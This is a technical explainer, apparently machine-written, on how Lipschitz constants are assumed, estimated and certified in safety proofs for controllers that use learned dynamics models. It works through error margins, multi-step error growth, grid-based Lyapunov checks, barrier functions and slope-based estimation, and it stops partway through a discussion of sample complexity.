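# Lipschitz Constants for Learned Dynamics: How They Are Assumed, Estimated and Certified in Safety Proofs

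## What a Lipschitz constant is and why safety proofs use one

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 2, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most twice that distance, wherever the input starts. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, and the idea is used throughout analysis and the theory of differential equations. Control engineers use it to help prove that a machine stays safe when its control software relies on a model learned from data.

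A robot's true dynamics are a function f that maps its current state (positions, speeds, joint angles) and control input to its next state. Nobody knows f exactly, because equations don't fully capture friction, slip and flexing parts. Engineers therefore record what the robot does and use the data to fit a learned model g, often a neural network, that predicts the next state.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as a component between the decision-making software and the machine that changes a command only when safety requires it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. When the monitor uses g to predict the result of a command, an error in g can lead it to approve an unsafe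 one. For example, if g predicts that a cart will end up 4 centimetres short of a wall, but the cart travels 5 centimetres farther than predicted, the filter has approved a command that causes a collision.

So the filter needs a limit on the model error f − g, including at states that nobody has recorded. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) points out that the error is known only at the training data, and that a planner will exploit errors in the learned model and return trajectories that the real system cannot follow. Data alone cannot limit the error elsewhere, since a function that passes through every recorded point may still take any value in between. Some assumption has to restrict how the error can change between the points. For this reason, the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical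 Systems* (2026) names Lipschitz continuity as the central assumption behind one family of guarantees.

### The definition

For a function h on a domain Z, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all a and b in Z.

The double bars are norms, which measure the length of a vector. Dividing the left side by ‖a − b‖ gives the slope between a and b, so L is the steepest slope between any two points in Z (or the value that such slopes approach without reaching).

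A Lipschitz constant means little without its domain. For example, air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so its slope grows in proportion to speed. The constant for speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second is twice the constant for 0 to 5, and no finite constant exists for all speeds. A global constant holds everywhere, but most physical systems have only local constants, which hold on a stated region.

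Papers often assume, as Kim and colleagues do, that the dynamics are "locally Lipschitz", meaning that some finite constant holds around each point. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* notes that on a compact domain (closed and bounded, in ordinary state spaces), one finite constant then covers the whole domain. This result shows that the constant exists but doesn't give its value. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) addresses the harder and more realistic case in which both the dynamics f and their Lipschitz constant are unknown and only finitely many observations exist. It seeks a probabilistic guarantee based on a statistical model of f.

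A Lipschitz constant can also depend on the norms used to measure distance. The definition in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses one norm for the input and another for the output, and the constant can differ for each pair. For example, a function that adds nine inputs and divides the sum by 3 has a constant of 1 when input distance is Euclidean. Its constant is 3 under the maximum norm, which records only the largest change in any single input. Multiplying the first constant by a distance in the maximum norm gives a bound on the change in output that is too small by a factor of three.

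Units have the same effect. If a cart's next velocity changes by 3 metres per second for every metre of position, the constant is 3, but measuring position in centimetres lowers it to 0.03 for the same cart. A state that mixes metres, radians and metres per second is harder to handle, because Euclidean distance then adds unlike quantities, and rescaling one of them changes both L and which data point is nearest. Safety limits also usually apply to single components, such as a maximum joint angle. The filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) therefore refines one bound on the whole state into a separate check for each component, using constants that it estimates locally while the system runs.

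Luo and colleagues state that, for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient. A domain is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With several outputs, the gradient becomes a matrix of partial derivatives, and for Euclidean lengths its norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Convexity matters because the proof adds up the slope along the line from a to b. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, the function can rise gradually from one tip to the other and take very different values at the two tips, even though they are close together. The largest gradient norm would then understate L.

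### From one data point to a new one

The main use of the constant is a short calculation, which Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, carry out for a planner that pairs it with a statistical estimate of L. Write z for a new pair of state and input, z̄ for the nearest data point, and e = f − g for the model error. At z̄ the error is available, since the engineer can compare the recorded next state with the predicted one. At z it is not. Start by adding and subtracting the error at the data point:

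e(z) = e(z̄) + [e(z) − e(z̄)].

The triangle inequality says that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(z̄)‖ + ‖e(z) − e(z̄)‖.

The last term is a difference between two values of the same function, which is what a Lipschitz constant limits. If L is the constant of e, then

‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(z̄)‖ + L · ‖z − z̄‖.

The error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest data point plus L times the distance between the two points. If the error at the data point is 0.02 m, the distance is 0.3 m and L is 0.1, the error at the new point is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05 m. The filter adds this bound to its constraints as the error margin ε. It therefore accepts a command if g predicts that the cart will end up 0.06 m from the wall, and rejects it if g predicts 0.04 m.

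The derivation holds for any training point z̄, not just the nearest. Chou and colleagues, who apply the argument to the rate of change of the state instead of the next state, evaluate the right-hand side at every training point and keep the smallest result. A more distant point can give a smaller limit if the model fits it better. For example, a point at distance 0.4 with an error of 0.005 gives a limit of 0.045.

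The constant in this bound is that of f − g, and the constant of f or g alone can't replace it. If f has slope 2 and g has slope 1.9, their difference has slope 0.1. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The same rule covers a difference, so someone who has only the two separate constants can use 3.9. The margin is then 1.19 instead of 0.05, which is valid but probably useless. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) calls the bound "trivial" when it comes from giving the true and learned functions one shared constant, and derives a tighter one by tracking the error through the network layer by layer.

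*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) applies the same reasoning directly to f, without using g. Each recorded transition confines f at a new state to an interval that widens with the distance between the new state and the recorded one, and the method takes the intersection of these intervals. Because the measurements carry bounded noise, each interval must also widen by the noise limits. The same correction applies to the example above. If the recorded next state may be off by 0.01, the true error at the data point could be 0.03, and the margin rises to 0.06.

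### From single points to a whole domain

A proof usually needs one margin for a region, so that it covers every state the filter may meet there. The worst case combines the largest error at any data point with the largest distance that any point of the region has to its nearest data point. That second quantity is the covering distance. Knuth and colleagues call it dispersion, while *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2026) calls it fill distance and proves the same inequality for any Lipschitz function, model errors included. The result is

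ε = (largest error at the data) + L × (covering distance).

Knuth and colleagues illustrate it with a one-dimensional system and a straight-line model on the interval from −1 to 2. The largest training error is 0.1161, the covering distance is 0.3633 and the error's Lipschitz constant is 0.1919, which together give a margin of about 0.186. They add that the constant can be larger outside the interval. The margin therefore applies only to states inside it.

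The number of points needed to reach a given covering distance grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A regular grid needs 64 points to bring the covering distance down to 0.1 in a square with sides of length 1. In a six-dimensional cube with the same side length, it needs 13 points along each side, or about 4.8 million in total. Knuth and colleagues avoid covering the whole space by requiring the planner to stay inside a trusted domain, which they define as the union of balls of some radius r around training points.

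A union of balls is generally not convex, so the largest gradient norm on it may not be a valid Lipschitz constant. The bound from the nearest training point still holds, because the line from a state to that point stays inside a single ball. But comparing a state with a distant training point, as Chou and colleagues allow, requires a constant that also holds across the gaps between balls.

### Constants, bounds and estimates

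The calculation treats L as given. In practice, the name "Lipschitz constant" is used for three different numbers. The true Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that satisfies the definition, and it can't be determined when f is unknown. A Lipschitz bound is any number proven to be at least as large as the true constant. A Lipschitz estimate is computed from samples and may be larger or smaller than the true constant.

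Published papers blur these terms. Knuth and colleagues, like many authors, call any number that satisfies the inequality "a" Lipschitz constant, which in the terms used here is a bound. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant that is "not necessarily tight", again a bound, and defends the assumption by pointing to the many methods that estimate the constant from data. Those methods make it easy to obtain a number, but the number may not be a bound, and the deterministic guarantee depends on it being one.

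Overestimating L keeps the safety proof valid, but underestimating it can break the proof, because L is used to compute an upper bound on the error. If L is set to 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the example, the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.08. The filter then rejects the command predicted to leave the cart 0.06 from the wall, which reduces performance, but the error is still at most 0.08. If L is set to 0.05, the margin shrinks to 0.035, and the filter accepts a command predicted to leave the cart 0.04 from the wall, even though the real error may reach 0.05. Knuth and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on an overestimate of the smallest Lipschitz constant.

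### Systems with no finite constant

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. If the output jumps, two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay at least a fixed distance apart, so the slope between them grows without limit. Continuous functions can also lack a Lipschitz constant. The square root, for example, is continuous at zero but infinitely steep there.

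This problem arises whenever a robot touches something. In *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021) give the example of a point mass that falls on flat ground and does not bounce. In a standard simulation with time step Δt, the velocity after a step that ends in contact is the height of the ground minus the starting height of the mass, divided by Δt. The slope with respect to starting height therefore has magnitude 1/Δt. With a step of 0.005 seconds, the magnitude is 200, so two masses that start such a step one millimetre apart in height end it with velocities that differ by 0.2 metres per second. Engineers prefer short steps for accuracy, but halving the step doubles the constant and so worsens the Lipschitz margin.

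A learned model does not remove the difficulty, because if the true dynamics f jump and the learned model g is continuous, then f − g jumps by the same amount. Neural networks are usually continuous, and Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) report in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that deep learning tends to produce the smoothest function that fits the data. They trained 100 networks on a mass falling onto soft ground and 100 on a mass falling onto ground 25 times stiffer. The mean squared error against the truth was 413% higher on the stiffer ground. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) likewise blame the usual assumption of continuous motion for unrealistic predictions of impact and sticking in *ContactNets*.

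A Lipschitz constant measured in a simulator with soft contact may be well below that of the hardware, because real objects are far stiffer. When Parmar and colleagues simulated a rolling die, the 10-centimetre cube sank 12 millimetres into the floor even at their stiffest setting, which is comparable to the default of the MuJoCo simulator.

Dense data does not help either if the nearest data point lies across the jump. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) considers a world model, written as program code, that leaves out a wall. The true and learned functions differ by 4.2 at the wall. A certificate based on sample coverage can rule out an error that large in the region studied only if both functions have Lipschitz constants of at most 1.80, but the true function has no finite constant at the wall. A related problem arises in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive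 Control* (2026), where the controller's output is Lipschitz only within separate regions of the state space. The paper's error bound holds only at states with a training point that is close enough and in the same region, and the regions may have any shape.

One solution is to give each regime its own dynamics. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, compute safe sets over continuous states and discrete modes together, and test the method on a four-legged robot. A finite constant may well exist within each mode, but a proof must also account for the switches between modes. Another solution is to smooth the contact. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (2026) does this and reports fewer violations of contact-force limits in simulation than with a standard filter. Smoothing can give the model a finite constant, but it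 doesn't change the physical system, so a guarantee for the real machine still needs a bound on the difference between the two.

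## Identifying the constants a safety guarantee depends on

The one-step margin uses only the Lipschitz constant of the model error f − g. Most published guarantees use several constants, because they also involve a controller, a prediction over many steps, or a function that marks the safe states, each with its own Lipschitz constant. Before estimating any of them, it helps to list all the constants in the proof and note for each one the function it applies to, the norm, the domain and where it enters the final margin.

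### Finding every constant in a proof

The easiest way to list the constants is to work backwards from the safety margin and find each step where the proof bounds the difference between two outputs of a function by a multiple of the distance between the inputs. The multiplier is a Lipschitz constant of that function, even if the paper calls it something else. It must hold for every pair of inputs that the step may compare, so those inputs determine its domain. It only has to account for the variables that differ between the two inputs. If both contain the same control command, for example, the proof needs only the constant with respect to the state.

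Symbols are a poor guide to these constants because their meanings vary between papers. The letter g stands for the learned predictor in *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, but for the true dynamics in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*. In papers on barrier functions, L_f h usually means the rate at which h changes along the dynamics f, not a Lipschitz constant. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses L for the scale of the process noise and g for a measure of the model's certainty. One sentence of its assumptions requires the nominal dynamics, the noise scale and the certainty measure all to be Lipschitz, which adds three constants to the list without giving them symbols.

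Other constants appear in disguise, for example as a bound on a gradient. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) splits the true dynamics into a known model and an unknown error, and bounds its prediction near a reference point by a sum of three terms:

- the statistical uncertainty at the reference point
- half the Lipschitz constant of the known model's gradient, times the squared distance
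- the Lipschitz constant of the unknown error, times the distance.

The unknown error has a finite Lipschitz constant because the paper assumes that the error has a bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of smooth functions built from a chosen kernel. Someone still has to supply that norm bound, so the assumption replaces one unknown constant with another. The paper also describes an alternative that linearises the fitted statistical model and so avoids Lipschitz arguments about the unknown error.

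### Error growth over a prediction horizon

A predictive filter applies g repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point. Let x(k) be the true state after k steps, x̂(k) the predicted state, and e(k) the distance between them. Both trajectories start at the same state and use the same commands, which the formulas below leave out. After one more step the difference is f(x(k)) − g(x̂(k)). Adding and subtracting g(x(k)) gives

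f(x) − g(x̂) = [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)].

The first bracket is the model error at the true state, which is at most ε. The second compares two outputs of g, so its length is at most L(g) · e(k). Together they give

e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + ε.

Since e(0) = 0, the next values are at most ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²). After n steps,

e(n) ≤ ε · (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε · (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nε if L = 1. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the horizon.

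The constant in this derivation belongs to g. Adding and subtracting f(x̂(k)) instead gives

f(x) − g(x̂) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − g(x̂)].

Now the model error is evaluated at the predicted state, and the constant is the Lipschitz constant of f. The recursion has the same form, so a reader can tell which constant applies only by checking where the proof evaluates ε. *ATLAS* bounds the one-step error along the true trajectory, so it uses the constant of the learned predictor.

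L(g) can be bounded by analysing the network, but using it requires ε to hold at true states, which aren't available to the filter in advance. With L(f), the filter can evaluate ε at predicted states, which are available, but f is unknown. If ε holds over a whole region that contains both trajectories, either constant is valid and the smaller one gives the tighter bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this for systems with random transitions, and shows that the bound is tight when the model is deterministic and linear. But an ε that covers a whole region usually comes from the Lipschitz constant of f − g, so even with a small certified L(g), the guarantee still depends on an assumption about the unknown f.

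The margin is very sensitive to L. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the margin is 0.20 for L = 1, about 0.57 for L = 1.1 and about 1.87 for L = 1.2. Increasing L by 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2, therefore more than triples the margin, whereas a 9% error in ε changes it by 9%.

Model predictive control, which plans a sequence of commands at every step, uses the bound to shrink its constraints. If the planned path is at least e(n) from every limit at each step n, the real path stays within the limits. *Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression* (2025) does this with a predictor that is discontinuous at the borders between clusters of data, so it has a finite constant only inside each cluster. The method uses the largest cluster constant and shrinks each cluster's constraint set separately. This keeps the planned state far enough from a border that the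 real state is in the same cluster, where the constant applies.

The bound also relies on the real system staying inside a domain. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026) warns that the constants must hold where the real system goes as well as where the prediction goes, and that soft constraints, which an optimiser may violate for a penalty, don't ensure this. The error bound is itself used to show that the real state stays inside the domain, and a step-by-step check keeps this argument from being circular. At each step k, the ball of radius e(k) around the predicted state must lie inside the region where L and ε hold. The real state is then in that region at step k, which justifies the bound at step k + 1.

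For long horizons, the margin can grow until no plan satisfies the constraints. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) attributes this kind of tightening to Marruedo and colleagues, who noted that propagating the error with a global constant can be overly conservative. The 2026 paper uses no Lipschitz constants. It sets a separate margin for each step from multi-step prediction errors measured on data, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

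Feedback can also limit the growth. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) reports that its prediction sets quickly become unreasonably large under a fixed sequence of commands, because such a sequence does not account for later corrections. It therefore adds a feedback law that contracts the sets. The margin then depends on the constant of the system and controller together. For example, if the next state is 1.2x + u and the feedback is u = −0.4x, the combined system is 0.8x. Its constant is 0.8, and the 20-step margin falls from 1.87 to about 0.05. But this benefit disappears if the parts are bounded separately. Because Lipschitz constants do not include signs, the constants 1.2 for the state, 1 for the command and 0.4 for the controller combine to 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the margin becomes about 200.

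### Checking a condition on a finite grid

Some guarantees require an inequality to hold at every state in a region. A computer can check only finitely many states, and a Lipschitz constant extends the result to the states in between.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use this method with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function v is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum relative to its rest position. If every step of the controlled system lowers v throughout the region where v is at most some number c, every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and converges to the target. Write π for the controller and

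d(x) = v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x)

for the change in v over one step. The proof needs d to be negative throughout the region, apart from the target itself.

Suppose every state is within a distance τ of some grid point and d has the Lipschitz constant L. Then d at any state is at most Lτ higher than at the nearest grid point. With τ = 0.01 and L = 5, this margin is 0.05, so if d is below −0.05 at every grid point, it is negative at every state. A value of −0.04 at a grid point is not enough, even though v falls there. The grid must also include points just outside the region if they are the nearest ones to states inside it.

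The constant of d is a composite. Berkenkamp and colleagues derive it as

L = L(v) · L(f) · (1 + L(π)) + L(v).

Moving the state by τ can change the command by up to L(π) · τ, so the combined input to f moves by up to (1 + L(π)) · τ. The output of f then moves by up to L(f) times that amount, and v changes by up to L(v) times the output's movement. The last L(v) comes from the −v(x) in the definition of d. With L(v) = 1, L(f) = 2 and L(π) = 1, the total is 5. If L(f) is really 3, the total is 7 and the required margin is 0.07 instead of 0.05. A grid point with d = −0.06 would pass the check at 0.05, but v could rise by as much as 0.01 at a nearby state.

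Of the three constants in the formula, L(f) is the hardest to justify because it depends on the unknown system. The engineer chooses v and π and can analyse both. Berkenkamp and colleagues compute a conservative constant for π from its neural network, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For v, they use local constants instead of a global one, which enlarges the certified region faster without weakening the proof. For L(f), they add the constant of a known prior model to the constant of its error, and they obtain the error's constant from a kernel assumption like the one described above. They also don't know f exactly at the grid points, so the check uses a statistical upper limit on v at the next state, which adds a further margin proportional to L(v) and the model's uncertainty.

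Their idealised exploration algorithm also uses L(f) to decide where it can experiment. It allows an experiment at a new state and command if a known safe pair is close enough, with a margin of L(v) · L(f) times the distance between them. If L(f) is too low, the algorithm may send the robot out of the safe region to collect data. The version they implemented uses the statistical model's confidence limits for this step instead. On a simulated pendulum, the region it certified after 50 data points lay inside the true one.

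The grid method can't verify states very close to the target. Because v can't fall below zero, a state where v is 0.03 can't pass a check that requires a drop of 0.05, however good the controller is. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that their initial controller is stable in a small region around the target. A finer grid shrinks the region that can't be verified but needs more points. In six dimensions, doubling L while keeping the same margin requires a grid twice as dense along each axis, with 64 times as many points.

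The grid distance τ and the Lipschitz constant must use the same norm. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all components. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses Euclidean distance, and gives τ = B√n/(N − 1) for a grid with N points per axis on a cube from −B to B in n dimensions. For a six-dimensional grid whose points are 0.02 apart along each axis, τ is about 0.024 in Euclidean distance but 0.06 in the 1-norm. Combining a 1-norm constant with the Euclidean τ would make the margin about 2.4 times too small. The 2026 paper also requires rounding each inequality in the cautious direction, since ordinary rounding can turn a narrow failure into a pass.

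Some grid checks do not involve the true dynamics. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) replaces part of a safety certificate with a repaired one and uses grids to bound both certificates on the sets where the system switches between them. That step uses only the Lipschitz constants of the certificates, which are known functions. By contrast, *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which studies railway power supplies, checks the rate of change of a Lyapunov function along the dynamics and uses an estimated Lipschitz constant for that rate. It concludes that the tightened condition rules out violations between grid points, but this holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant.

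### Barrier functions built from samples

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman, Kashani and Danielson, November 2025) presents a method for learning a barrier function W from recorded transitions without fitting a model of the dynamics. A state counts as safe if W is zero or negative there, and the method seeks a safe set that the system can always remain in.

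The recorded states become the corners of triangles in two dimensions, or of their higher-dimensional counterparts, and W is linear on each triangle. At each corner x, with recorded next state x⁺, the method requires

W(x⁺) − γ · W(x) + b · L(f) · c < 0.

Here γ is a non-negative number that the method chooses for each triangle, b bounds the slope of W, and c is the longest distance between corners of the triangle. Without the last term, b · L(f) · c, the condition would only guarantee that recorded safe states lead to safe states. This term covers the rest of the triangle because f at an interior point can differ from the matching average of its corner values by at most L(f) · c, and W can magnify that difference by at most b. Because c is specific to each triangle, the method can sample densely in some places and sparsely in others, whereas a uniform grid check needs its worst-case spacing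 everywhere.

One test system was nonlinear and was sampled at 10,201 points, spaced 0.02 apart, on the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. If diagonals split the grid squares into triangles, c is about 0.028. The paper uses L = 4.05, so the margin is about 0.115 for b = 1. The paper gives the system's equations, and the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian on the square is about 4.03, so 4.05 is a valid and almost tight bound. For a linear test system, the paper uses the spectral norm of the system's matrix, 0.5837.

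A user with an unknown system cannot compute the Lipschitz constant from equations, so they rely on the paper's assumption that it is known. The constant must hold in the Euclidean norm over all allowed states and commands. The paper calls this "a reasonable assumption in a data-driven context", citing five works on estimating such constants from data.

That defence isn't enough for the guarantee in the title, because an estimate may fall below L(f). An estimator can come with a proof that it approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, or that it is high enough with a stated probability. Both proofs are useful, but they make the safety guarantee asymptotic or probabilistic rather than deterministic. The assumption is reasonable when physical knowledge supplies the bound. Otherwise the theorem is still correct, but nobody has shown that it applies. The experiments don't show this either,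 because both constants come from systems with known equations.

Related papers also base their guarantees on estimated Lipschitz constants. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) claims a correctness guarantee for barrier certificates whose margin contains these constants, and gives an algorithm for estimating them from data. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) first estimates the constants of both the barrier function and the dynamics, then derives a confidence level from the number of random samples. A user who reports that confidence level should also say how likely the estimates are to be too low. For deterministic systems, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* lists two alternatives to Lipschitz conditions as a basis for such certificates, which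 are probabilistic guarantees from random scenarios and methods that exploit known structure in the system.

A constant may also fail to exist in the form a proof assumes. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) describes a method that keeps a reference model safe and makes a real aircraft follow it. Its margin uses two constants, L₁ and L₂. The barrier function h differs between the aircraft and the reference by at most L₁ times the distance between them. The rate of change of h differs by at most L₂ times the difference between the rates of change of the two states.

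In the simulation, h is the squared distance to the centre of a spherical obstacle minus its squared radius. L₁ then exists on any bounded region, but a finite L₂ may not. Suppose the reference and the aircraft are on the same line through the obstacle's centre, 3 metres and 4 metres from it, and both fly towards it at a constant 1 metre per second. Their states change at identical rates, so the assumption requires h to change at the same rate for both. But h falls at 6 square metres per second for the reference and 8 for the aircraft, so no finite L₂ covers this case. The assumption could still hold along particular flights, but it doesn't follow from the smoothness of h, so a user would have to verify it separately.

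### Why a certificate for g does not cover f

Many of these proofs need L(f) or L(f − g), while the function that an engineer can analyse completely is g. The rule for sums of functions links the three constants:

L(f − g) ≤ L(f) + L(g),

provided that all three use the same domain and norms. The inequality does not allow anyone to leave out L(f). Rearranging the functions gives L(f) ≤ L(g) + L(f − g), which yields a bound on f from one on g, but only for someone who already has the constant of the model error.

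Neither a certificate for L(g) nor a perfect fit to the data limits the slope of the true system f. For example, let f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x) and let the model be g(x) = x. The constant of g is exactly 1, and g is never wrong by more than 0.05. If the data points are spaced π/100 (about 0.031) apart starting from zero, g fits all of them perfectly. Yet the slope of f reaches 6, and f − g has a constant of 5. Asadi and colleagues report benefits from controlling the constant of a neural network model, but this controls how the model's predictions spread and does not change the slope of the true system.

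*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this substitution openly. One step of its safety proof needs the norm of the true system's matrix of partial derivatives. Because the true dynamics are not available, the proof uses the learned model's norm "as a proxy". The same step bounds the error at a single state using a relative error that the paper defines as an average, but the error at one state can be well above the average. The resulting threshold may be a useful guide for design, but the proof doesn't establish it for the real traffic system.

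*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* is in a better position, because its target function is a controller that a computer can evaluate anywhere. The paper computes a Lipschitz bound of 3.4999 for the neural network that imitates the controller, using the network's layers, and estimates a constant of 3.1531 for the controller itself from finite differences at 10,000 points. If both use the same norms, the sum inequality gives 6.653 for the difference between the two functions. The paper allows a total error of 0.05 and sets aside 0.01 for errors at the training points, which leaves 0.04, so every state would have to be within about 0.006 of a suitable training point. The 6.653 is still an estimate, because the controller's constant is estimated.

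The table lists the constants for each use and what happens if someone enters a value that is too low or too high.

| Use | Constant needed | Effect of an error in it |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error margin | f − g | The margin shifts in proportion to the distance from the data |
| Prediction over n steps, ε at true states | g, with respect to the state | The error compounds: 1.2 instead of 1.1 more than triples a 20-step margin |
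| Prediction over n steps, ε at predicted states | f, with respect to the state | The same compounding, but in a constant that nobody can compute from g |
| Lyapunov condition on a grid | v, f and π combined | Too low: v may rise between grid points that pass. Too high: the grid needs many more points |
| Barrier function from samples | f, together with the slope limit b on W | Too low: the system may leave the "safe" set. Too high: the method may find no safe set |

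## Estimating a constant from the steepest observed slope

The constants of f and f − g depend on a system that nobody can analyse completely, so engineers often estimate them from recorded data. The basic method takes every pair of samples, divides the difference between their outputs by the distance between their inputs, and keeps the largest of these observed slopes:

L̂ = max over all pairs i ≠ j of ‖h(zᵢ) − h(zⱼ)‖ / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖.

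Here h is the function whose Lipschitz constant the proof uses. Its outputs are the recorded next states if h is f, or the differences between the recorded and predicted next states if h is f − g, so the same data set can be used for both. With 1,000 samples there are 499,500 pairs to compare.

Without noise, the estimate L̂ can never exceed the true constant L. The outputs of any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them, so even the steepest observed slope is at most L. New samples add pairs without removing any, so L̂ can only stay the same or rise. It therefore approaches L from below, and any error is an underestimate, which can invalidate a safety proof.

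### A steep region between the samples

The error can be large even for a simple function. Let f(x) be 0.5x on the interval from 0 to 1, plus a tent-shaped bump, 0.01 wide and only 0.025 high, that rises with slope 5 and falls with slope −5. The slope of f is 5.5 on the bump's rising side and −4.5 on its falling side, so L = 5.5.

A sample drawn uniformly at random misses the bump with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 300 samples it is still about 5%. If they all miss, every observed slope is exactly 0.5 and the estimate is 11 times too small. The samples then lie on a straight line, so the error can't be detected from them.

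The estimate is worse for the model error f − g. A learned model g(x) = 0.5x fits all these samples exactly, so every observed slope of f − g is zero, although the true Lipschitz constant of f − g is 5. The error margin is the largest error at the data plus the estimated L times the covering distance, so it is also zero, while the real error reaches 0.025.

The estimate reaches 5.5 only if two samples fall on the rising side of the bump, and with 300 samples the chance of that is about 44%. One sample inside the bump is not enough, because a sample at the peak and another sample 0.01 to its left give a slope of only 3.

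In higher dimensions, a steep region is much easier to miss. If the bump occupies a cube of side 0.1 inside a six-dimensional cube of side 1, it fills one millionth of the volume. 100,000 uniform samples will all miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of placing at least one inside.

More data alone can't turn the estimate into a bound. For any finite set of samples and any proposed bound, there is a function that passes through every sample and has a narrow bump between them that is steeper than the bound. The data are the same with or without the bump, so no formula that uses only the data can detect it. Random sampling doesn't provide a confidence level either, since a narrower bump is more likely to be missed. If the bump in the example were 0.0001 wide, 300 samples would miss it 97% of the time. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence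 a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, likewise concludes that for noisy simulations it is impossible to estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every possible input.

### What a curvature bound adds

A limit on curvature rules out very narrow bumps, because the slope then needs some distance to build up. Suppose that f has one input, that its second derivative never exceeds K in magnitude, and that the samples form a grid with spacing h that includes both ends of the interval. The steepest point x* lies between two neighbouring samples. The observed slope between those samples is the average of the derivative over the gap. At any point t in the gap, the derivative differs from its value at x* by at most K · |t − x*|, and the average of |t − x*| over the gap is at most h/2. Therefore

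L ≤ L̂ + K · h/2.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With K = 10 and h = 0.01, it is only 0.05 above the largest observed slope.

No finite K works for the tent, because its slope jumps at the corners. A rounded bump of the same width with slopes of 5 and −5 needs a K of at least 2,000, since its slope must go from 0 to 5, then to −5, and back to 0 within a distance of 0.01. An engineer who knows that K is at most 10 can therefore rule out such a bump before taking any samples.

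K can't be determined from the samples, for the same reason that L can't, so it has to come from knowledge of the system. Relying on K instead of L can still be worthwhile, because a loose value of K matters less as the grid becomes finer, while a loose guess for L doesn't improve with more data. If K = 100, for example, the added term K · h/2 is 0.5 at a spacing of h = 0.01, but only 0.05 at h = 0.001.

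### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, work out how much data this approach requires in d dimensions. The proofs also appear in the first author's Oxford thesis, Huang (2023), *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*. The domain is a cube with sides of length M, and K limits all second partial derivatives. Without noise, any method that guarantees an error below ε for every such function needs at least a constant times

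(MK/ε)ᵈ

samples, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones.

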